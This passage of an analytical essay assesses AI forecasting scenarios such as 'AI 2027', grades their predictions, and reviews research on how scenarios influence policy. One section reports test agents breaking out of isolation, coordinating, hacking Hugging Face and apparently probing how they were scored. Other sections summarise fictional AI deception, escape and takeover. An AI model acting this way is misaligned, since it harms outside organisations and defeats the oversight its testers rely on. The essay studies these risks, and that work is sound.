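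The comparison was fairly easy to win, since people on forecasting platforms pick questions that interest them and aren't looking for early signs of extinction. The superforecasters also spent no more than a minute on each question, and were predicting how the answers would change their minds. Nobody will know whether those predictions were right until the answers start to arrive in 2030. Even the best question would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty, so a few good questions won't settle the argument about AI risk.

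The institute's most useful finding may be that the two sides want different signposts. The worried experts chose questions about alignment and advanced capabilities, while the more sceptical superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split. Theoretical arguments didn't persuade the sceptics, but they said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The worried group would relax somewhat if years passed without such demonstrations. If only one side chose the signposts, many of the questions could therefore be answered "yes" without changing any minds on the other side.

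### The record of *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It tells a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), the most systematic grading of the story's first three years, picks out 35 predictions and scores each one.

| Year in the story | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
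|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The last row corrects an addition error in the original.)

The evaluator was most impressed by the predictions that AI companies would earn enough in 2023 to recover their training costs within a year or so, that models in 2024 wouldn't be much bigger than the year before, and that the largest training run by then would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. The clear mistakes, which included predicting an end to the chip shortage in 2024 and fading hype about chatbots, were all on questions where experts had no consensus.

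The evaluator spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. Some predictions, such as "the hype is building" in 2022, are too vague to grade any other way. One of the evaluator's favourite hits was the prediction that companies wouldn't train "substantially bigger" models in 2024. The journalist Clara Collier disagreed in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, pointing out that companies did train some bigger models that year. Both judgments are reasonable, because the story never defines "substantially bigger".

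Kokotajlo and Collier also went through the story's predictions for 2025 and 2026. In 2025, developers stop focusing on bigger models and instead let models work longer, in organized groups, before answering. This describes the reasoning models and agents that companies went on to build well. AI assistants arrive in the story's 2026, which Kokotajlo also counts as correct. Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots by then in the story, and he thinks the real number is already in the billions.

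His biggest miss was predicting that AI propaganda and censorship would divide the internet until conservatives and liberals used entirely separate technology. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he is unsure how much hidden influence AI has had. He correctly predicted that developers would create agents, but he expected them to do it by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. They used coding, maths and web research instead.

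In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's 2021 story, "He got it all right", before listing several exceptions. The grading shows a good record but not that good, with 54% of his predictions fully right. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them all a year later. Its predictions from 2018 to 2025 scored 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% were fully right. Kokotajlo's were harder in one way, because some looked three years ahead. But an evaluator chose which of his sentences to count after the events had happened.

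### How *AI 2027* is doing

*AI 2027* contains more numbers, which make it easier to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded it themselves in February by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the story. If a milestone takes 18 months instead of the predicted 12, progress is running at 12/18, or 67%, of the predicted pace. They estimated the overall pace at about 65% of the prediction and judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

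| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its closest rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The story begins in April 2025 and has AI advancing from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, the advance would happen 32 to 51 months after the start, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

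The 65% depends on how they combined the measures. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which interests them less than what AI can do with it, so they averaged the predictions within each category before combining the categories. A plain average of the 15 would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. Their reason for the grouping is sensible, but someone who wanted *AI 2027* to look more accurate could have chosen a different average.

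Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) repeated the exercise in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace, with 75% as their main figure. At that pace, companies would have an AI they valued more than all their human programmers by mid-2027. But the rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the update also dropped some old predictions from the evaluation, including those about mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been disappointing.

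Lifland and colleagues found bigger mistakes in the story's predictions about politics in 2026. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI projects and directing new chips to them. They say this doesn't seem to have happened. Their worst numerical prediction was about how much the public would care about AI, although they wonder whether they picked the wrong survey to measure it.

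Errors like these reveal a weakness in the pace measure. A multiplier assumes that events are following the story, only faster or slower. If China never nationalizes its AI research, that prediction is wrong, and a figure such as 75% of the predicted pace can't describe the error. Under Lifland and Kokotajlo's method, graders check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely" before calculating a speed, but the method doesn't specify how many failed predictions would count as veering off. Without such a limit, almost any future in which AI improves can pass as a slower version of *AI 2027*.

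### Titotal's criticism of the timeline model

The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from a mathematical model of AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system can complete reliably. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as Titotal published a long critique of this model. One main target was a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, an endless series of doublings takes

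d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d.

If the first doubling takes four months, the accelerating curve makes the time horizon infinite after 40 months, whatever the AI can do at the start. If superhuman coding requires ten doublings, the curve reaches it in about 26 months. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, it would need roughly ten more doublings, which would add only nine months, compared with 40 under steady doubling. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumption that progress accelerates, and Titotal argued that neither past data nor theory gave much support for this particular curve.

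The team partly conceded the point. A note added to *AI 2027* in July 2025 says that updates to the forecast had pushed its median back by a year and a half, but that 2027 remained a serious possibility. The team still defended an accelerating curve, arguing that an AI able to do any task a person can, however long, has no finite time horizon. This is a reasonable argument that the curve must bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show when.

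Lifland and colleagues now describe the old model's dependence on time horizons as a huge weakness, because people disagree about how sharply the curve bends and so get vastly different dates. Their new model gives the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. The old model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but Lifland set his own forecast at 2030 at the time, to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

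The model also caused a problem for the grading, because the team had published a graph of expected time horizons that contained an error. Real progress was running at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that put the superhuman coder in March 2027. A reader who saw the graph in 2025 would reasonably call 66% the true score, since the graph was the public prediction.

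Complicated forecasts often depend on one number like this. A commenter on the Lifland and Kokotajlo grading brought up an earlier model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. According to Scott Alexander's review, many of the model's inputs were about right, including spending and the price of computing power, but its forecast was still off because it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%.

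### The agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

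*AI 2027* had described some of this. Its AI companies train agents that turn out to be good hackers, and its models deceive researchers to get better ratings. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it escaped. Two months later, OpenBrain gives a thousand copies of its next model an internet connection and trains them to do research together for a higher score.

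But in the story's version of 2026, no AI attacks an outside organization. Only tests show that Agent-2 could escape, and the safety team doesn't know whether it would want to. Chinese spies carry out the story's major theft. Copies of the AI work together because OpenBrain told them to, whereas the agents in July found a way to cooperate that nobody had approved. The danger in July also came from the test itself, while the story treats testing as a way to discover danger. *What 2026 Looks Like* was further off. In it, researchers contrive situations in which an AI could profit from treachery and argue about the confusing results, but these situations remain experiments.

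The attack also exposed a gap in how *AI 2027* describes security. The story rates OpenBrain's defences by which people they can keep out, such as criminal gangs or disgruntled employees, but its list doesn't include a company's own AI agents. When Lifland and colleagues graded the story's security prediction in August, they weren't sure where to put these agents. They concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't yet secure against them, and so hadn't reached the level the story predicted.

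Counting the July attack as a successful prediction would be generous. A long story about AI contains so many incidents that readers can later match one to almost any real event. A fair test needs a question written in advance, and McCaslin and colleagues had one that nearly fits this attack. The question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable or destroy an AI that has sought power, for example by hacking. The agents did hack, but anyone judging the question would still need to know how much it cost to stop them and whether shutting down a test counts as disabling an AI.

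The 2026 State of AI Report sets clearer signposts for the next year. One is a deployed agent copying itself outside its environment and continuing to operate after the original is shut down. Another is an AI-led attack stealing the complete weights of a leading company's closed model. If the first happens in 2027, it will be much better evidence for the escape described in *AI 2027* than the attack on Hugging Face was.

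### How much a good record proves

People still discuss *What 2026 Looks Like* because so much of it came true. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several confident predictions that did badly, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and one developer's 60% probability that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar problems that year. Suppose 100 people publish stories about the future of AI, and each has a 2% chance of looking as good as *What 2026 Looks Like* through luck alone. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and readers would hear mostly about that one.

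This explanation works less well for *AI 2027*, which was famous before anyone could grade it. If a predictor's second attempt also does fairly well, the first is less likely to have been luck. Somebody could remove the selection effect from the 2021 story by grading every dated scenario that AI Impacts collected that year, including the ones nobody remembers.

A larger problem is that people who disagree about the ending predict the same graded steps. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that Lifland and the AI company Mechanize differ less over how fast benchmark scores will rise than over what high scores would mean. If both sides predict better coding agents and rising revenue, those events can't show which side is right.

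Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that *AI 2027* is broadly right about a takeover. The reader would expect progress like that of 2025 and 2026 with 60% probability if the story is right, and 40% if AI will remain under control. After seeing the progress, the reader's estimate should rise to

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 14%.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his track record should persuade her of the rest. He said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He noted that *AI 2027* extends fewer years into the future than his earlier story but covers more technological changes, including AI that automates its own development. His team acknowledges in the scenario that trends from 2025 are a poor guide to those later stages.

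Some of the later steps may not be checkable. In April 2027, OpenBrain's researchers see their new model, Agent-3, fabricate data less often as training goes on, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. A commenter on the February grading complained that real graders have the same problem, since they can score a benchmark but can't score whether a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Dated questions won't help with this step until researchers develop a test that can tell an honest model from a skilled liar.

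Critics can make the record more informative by publishing their own predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2027 AI still won't be "meaningfully self-improving" and nothing particularly scary will have happened. The second claim fails the clairvoyance test, since people already disagree about how scary the July attack was. The first comes much closer to a real disagreement with *AI 2027*, which at 75% of its original pace would have AI replacing human programmers by mid-2027. If the two sides agreed now on how to measure self-improvement, they could settle part of their argument by the end of that year.

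## Making an abstract risk something policymakers can act on

An official who accepts a forecast still has to decide how to respond. Defenders of concrete scenarios say that stories help with this, but they often treat four different effects as one. A scenario can get an official's attention, show how a danger would arise, lead to a decision, or lead to a better decision than the official would otherwise have made. Each of the first three can happen without the next. For example, a president can watch an alarming film and do nothing, or act on it immediately and do the wrong thing.

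The evidence that stories draw attention to a risk is stronger than the evidence that they influence or improve government decisions. Experiments show that stories can make a risk feel closer and sometimes change which policies people support. There is at least one good historical case of a story leading to a government decision, but it is much harder to show that a story made a decision better.

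### What an official needs to know

Some people who take AI risk seriously also complain that it is too abstract to act on. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that safety researchers mostly describe loss of control vaguely, as a situation where an AI much smarter than people pursues goals that conflict with ours and nobody can contain it. This description shows that a catastrophe is conceivable, but it isn't specific enough for any particular ministry to know what to do. Dubber and Lazar think it can even encourage delay, because an official who has heard only the general argument may decide to wait for clearer evidence.

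Dubber and Lazar describe a more specific danger, AI that plans and carries out cyberattacks for a military without human direction. States have reasons to build it, since being able to cut off another country's electricity or water is a powerful threat. If such a system escaped control, it could copy itself, and unlike a rogue tank it would never run out of fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar recommend three measures, any of which a government could start on now: keeping these weapons away from rogue actors, researching ways to disable an escaped agent, and making sure that essential services can run without computers.

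People who ask how exactly an AI would kill everyone often hear that nobody can predict which moves Magnus Carlsen would use to beat an amateur at chess, but he would still win. This is a fair reply to someone who doubts the danger because they can't see how it would happen. It also supports one policy, a ban on superintelligence, because the case for a ban doesn't depend on knowing how the AI would win. But someone who has to protect a power grid needs to know how an AI would attack it. A superintelligence could probably choose another target, so protecting one target at a time should work best against less capable systems.

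The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 were a partial test of Dubber and Lazar's scenario. The agents belonged to AI companies, not to a military. Controls on the spread of cyberweapons wouldn't have helped, but a better way to disable runaway agents might have. A scenario can therefore be wrong about whose agents cause the harm and still include a useful defence.

A scenario helps policymakers decide mainly by specifying who must act, by when, with what legal authority and in response to what warning sign. One of the stories in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* does part of this. In late 2027 a fictional American company, OmniAI, prepares to publish a powerful model that anyone can download. It hesitates because its tests show the model can find obscure flaws in software, but it adds safeguards and publishes. Governments don't object because they find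 open models useful for public services. In December a research group removes the safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored copies to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. The US, the EU and China then rush through laws against publishing very large models, but nobody can recall the copies already online.

| What an official needs to know | A general warning about open models | The OmniAI story |
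|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Governments | Governments that could restrict OmniAI's release |
| When | Soon | Before the model goes online in late 2027 |
| Warning sign | More capable models | Tests in which a model finds obscure software flaws |
| Legal authority | Not stated | Not stated |

The most useful part of the scenario for policymakers is its deadline, which a general warning doesn't convey. The laws in the story come too late, but they might have worked a few months earlier.

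Scenario writers can easily overlook who has the legal authority to act, because characters in a story don't need it. Under the US Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order emergency measures on the electricity grid once the president has identified a grid security emergency. For computer attacks, the law's definition of such an emergency refers to a "malicious act". If AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face disrupted a grid to find out how a test was scored, lawyers might disagree about whether the act was malicious. A written scenario could let them debate that question before an emergency occurs.

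### Why vivid writing isn't enough

In 1982, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and found little support for the intuitive idea that vivid writing persuades people better than dry writing. The marketing study *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* also describes vividness as sometimes helping a message, sometimes harming it and sometimes making no difference. It suggests that the effect depends on whether the information people have in mind is favourable to the message. A takeover scene that reminds a minister of *The Terminator* could therefore make AI risk seem less credible. In 2016, Blondé and Girandola were still trying to clarify the effect in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, using a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies).

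A vivid scenario may still be better than a dull report, despite these results. People in an experiment usually read whatever the researcher hands them, while an official chooses among dozens of documents. Vivid writing could lead the official to open one document rather than another, even if it doesn't make the argument more convincing.

Psychologists have found a stronger connection between absorption in a story and belief. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a child in a shopping mall. Readers who felt more absorbed in it were more likely to hold beliefs that fitted the story, for example that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. This is mostly a correlation, and people who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping. But presenting the story as fact or as fiction made little difference,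 which suggests that a note telling readers not to take a scenario's details literally will have less effect than its writers hope.

### Making a distant risk feel close

A story may be more persuasive if it is about the reader. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine* with software that helps people write about a policy risk affecting their own lives. Participants answered questions about themselves, and the software used the answers to write an opening. Participants then continued the story for about six minutes, accepting or rejecting the AI's suggestions.

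The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to American science funding. In the story, the participant had to wait 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same general topic, and another used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the personalized stories increased people's sense that the risk was close to them and their support for acting on it. An effect of 0.36 would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 64th percentile.

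| Effect of writing a personal story | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer | Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels closer | Writing about something else | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More support for action | Reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More support for action | Writing about something else | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

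The two risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but support for action rose much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less politically divisive. Familiarity also seems to matter. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story raised support by 0.32 compared with the expert's story, but it made little difference among people who knew more. The second experiment also measured support with seven questions instead of two, which may explain some of the gap between the two risks.

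Their analysis suggests that the stories changed attitudes mainly by making the risk feel relevant, and that being absorbed in the story had little separate effect. If so, most AI takeover scenarios are told from the wrong viewpoint to persuade the public. *AI 2027* is mainly about a company's managers and two governments, so a nurse in Leeds who reads it won't learn what happens at her hospital until very late, if at all.

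"Concrete" can also mean familiar. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, where they advise campaigners to talk about harms that people already recognize from daily life. They showed 1,063 Americans repeated sets of four short messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. They argue that *AI 2027* got media attention but had limited power to mobilize the public, partly because people underestimate exponential growth and so find the story unrealistic.

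The test compared short messages, so it doesn't show how people would respond to an existential risk after reading a full scenario. It also measured what people found compelling, not what they later did. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that dates and plot are enough to make a risk feel real.

Relying on the more popular messages also has a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that worries about jobs and children will create political demand for rules that reduce other AI risks too. But a government could address many of those worries with retraining schemes and age limits on chatbots, which would do very little to stop a takeover. The strategy needs some way to turn these worries into support for the less popular policies.

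Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that, in focus groups with liberal and conservative Americans, the most effective account began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, and only then raised the possibility of catastrophe. This is weak evidence, since focus groups are small and the firm was looking for a message that worked. But the order makes sense, because an event that has already happened connects present problems to a future that many people find hard to believe.

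### Who changes their mind

Arguments about AI extinction change some people's estimates of the risk, at least in the short term. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled a Harvard audience before and after Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered questions. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average estimate rose about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% gave the same answer both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look bigger than it was.

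Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Confidence also increased most among people who had known little beforehand. They may have learned a lot, but an hour with one persuasive speaker can also make a difficult question seem more settled than it is.

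The survey had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, which was not a scenario. Even so, the pattern resembles the science-funding experiment, where people unfamiliar with the subject also changed their views more. If officials are similar, a scenario will most influence ministers who are new to the subject, who are also the least able to spot its mistakes.

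### A president asks about a film

The best historical case of a story leading to a decision is *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Fred Kaplan describes the film's effect in *Dark Territory* (2016), his history of cyberwarfare. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David that June. A few days later, at a White House meeting, he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

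The film drew Reagan's attention to a risk that experts already understood. Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist, had warned about the vulnerability of shared computers in 1967, and the screenwriters consulted him while working on the script. Experts could therefore already answer Reagan's question, and the person he asked was obliged to find out. Without these two conditions, the film would probably not have led him to act.

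It isn't clear that the film helped the government choose a better policy. The directive gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a large role in protecting civilian computers. Many in Congress didn't want a spy agency to have that power, and a 1987 law gave responsibility for most civilian government systems to the National Bureau of Standards. The government probably did benefit from taking computer security seriously sooner, though some officials were worried enough that they might eventually have persuaded Reagan without the film.

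### A warning that came with details

Crimson Contagion had much more of the detail that officials need. The US Department of Health and Human Services ran this series of exercises between January and August 2019 with other federal agencies, 12 states and many local organizations. In the scenario, a new flu virus emerges in China, travellers carry it abroad, and the first American case appears in Chicago. 110 million Americans are expected to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

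In March 2020, during the Covid pandemic, the *New York Times* reported on the department's draft findings from the previous October. Participants in the exercise had been unsure which agency was in charge. States had trouble getting supplies, and the country couldn't quickly make enough protective equipment. Much the same happened in 2020. The White House told the newspaper that it had responded to the exercise with an executive order on flu vaccines, but the order didn't solve the shortages or settle who was in charge.

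The draft was dated October 2019, about three months before the first confirmed American Covid case. That was too little time to build up a mask industry, but enough to decide which agency would lead. The exercise helped officials understand a long list of problems, but it didn't force anyone to make a choice, and no president was demanding an answer within a week.

People remember *WarGames* because Reagan acted on it, and Crimson Contagion because a pandemic followed. Hundreds of other films about technology led to no directive, and an exercise that prevents a disaster rarely makes the news, so these two cases don't show that films work better than exercises.

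### Scenarios written for government

Some AI scenarios come from inside government, so someone with authority has at least asked for them. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set the office developed in 2023 and published in 2025. For the original set, the team identified five important uncertainties and described two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible ones, and experts chose the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The June 2026 update uses six uncertainties because it separates job losses from how widely people use AI.

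| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Less disruption than expected, and most security measures work |
| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Considerable job losses, and security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom in which people still supervise most work |
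| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses, with most profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Misaligned systems pose severe risks while rivals neglect safety |

The scenarios leave out UK government action so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes. For example, a retraining scheme that works in Slow Burn might fail in Transformation Economy, so an official could design it to switch to income support if unemployment passes a certain level. The scenarios are also broad, which makes Take-Off hard to use until a department works out what it would mean for hospitals or the electricity grid. The office encourages departments to write more detailed versions themselves.

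It doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so officials can easily favour the future in which their existing policy works.

According to the office's foreword, people across government have used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, but it doesn't name a policy that changed. Departments could produce much better evidence by writing down their preferred policy before a scenario workshop, then recording afterwards what they changed and why.

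The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used a similar method to develop scenarios for policymakers. It began with 25 factors that could affect major decisions about AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and published five scenarios with two endings each.

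Choosing scenarios for their relevance helps busy readers, but it means the set isn't a fair sample of possible futures. The team left out the combination in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse matters more for policy, not because it thought the harmless version unlikely. A reader who doesn't know this could conclude that powerful open models nearly always end in disaster. The think tank also tells policymakers that futures without major disruption are unlikely. That may be right, but the evidence has to come from what AI can already do, because the scenarios were partly chosen to be thought-provoking.

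In Plateau, one of the five scenarios, investment falls and progress stalls by late 2026. This hasn't happened, but policymakers can still use the scenario to check whether a policy would be a serious mistake if progress stopped later.

### The vice president reads *AI 2027*

In May 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on while America stopped.

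This is close to the dilemma that OpenBrain and the US government face in the story. Vance had clearly paid attention, and his answer identified the main obstacle to a pause. But the worry about China was already common in Washington, so the answer doesn't show that he learned it from *AI 2027*, and he didn't commit to anything. The scenario also has two endings, so one official might conclude from it that America should negotiate with China, and another that it has to win.

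### Whether policymakers read them

The most practical objection is that politicians don't have time to read long scenarios. In a forum thread about the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one commenter complained that it was too strange for people who spend their days on ordinary politics and don't know or care what "acausal trade" is. Another replied that politicians' staff might read it, and that writing scenarios can earn authors enough standing to give advice in person. He doubted that Senator Bernie Sanders would have interviewed Kokotajlo without *AI 2027*.

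That seems plausible, and it means a scenario can influence officials who never open it. Those officials get a staff member's summary or a conversation with the author instead, so they may miss the causal detail that took months to write. The UK set deals with this better because it summarizes each future in a few sentences and the office offers briefings and workshops.

LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes a study that emailed all of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators about AI in late 2021 and invited them to a webinar. The researchers randomly varied whether each email emphasized a story or expert information. Stories did about as well as expert information at getting legislators to engage. That's encouraging for scenario writers, though stories had no advantage, and interest in a webinar doesn't show that a legislator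 would vote differently.

### Whether one story can point them at the wrong threat

Stories also favour dangers that are easy to describe. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that writers can vividly describe a superintelligence going wrong, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. A slow loss of human influence over the economy might be just as serious, but would make a much less exciting story. Another concern, from earlier experiments on imagination, is that working through one future can make it seem more likely.

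Analysts usually guard against choosing the wrong scenario by writing several, as the British team and the Centre for Future Generations did. This helps only if the scenarios differ in the way that matters, and the same few people often decide what matters. It may be more useful to look for responses that work against several threats. The Crimson Contagion exercise simulated influenza rather than COVID-19, but a clear chain of command would have helped against either disease. *WarGames* was about a teenage hacker, and Vessey's investigation was useful because it considered other threats too.

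Preparing for one scenario helps with others only when the preparations are general. Stocks of a particular flu vaccine don't protect against a coronavirus, and a government that spends everything on preventing the theft of model weights will be no better prepared for AI agents escaping from its own companies. The more expensive and specialized a measure is, the less a single scenario can justify it.

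### Whether takeover stories distort policy

Many critics think stories about AI takeover have already drawn attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they mustn't distract policymakers. But the committee also said nobody could rule out a catastrophe, and noted the lack of early-warning signs. One purpose of scenarios is to choose such signs in advance.

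Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts ordinary people from AI's immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, some people read five news headlines and short summaries about AI as an existential threat. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first and third experiments, the existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants remained more worried about immediate harms than about existential risks.

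The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. On balance, these results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between AI risks. However, the participants in 2024 read only a few headlines, which is much less than a full scenario.

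A person can worry about deepfakes without worrying less about extinction, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on one has a month less for the other. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's findings leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that policy has already shifted. They cite a 2023 speech in which the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models, which an AI safety group helped to draft. Critics said the bill steered debate towards speculative threats. These examples show that the arguments reached politicians, but not that any work on present harms stopped.

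In 2024, California legislators seem to have taken up catastrophic AI risk without neglecting other harms from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk, that September, but around the same time he signed 17 other AI bills, including several on deepfakes. Legislators might have passed even more of these other bills without the long fight over SB 1047. To find out, researchers would need to track committee time, budgets and staff in several legislatures, and compare those that took up catastrophic risk with those that didn't.
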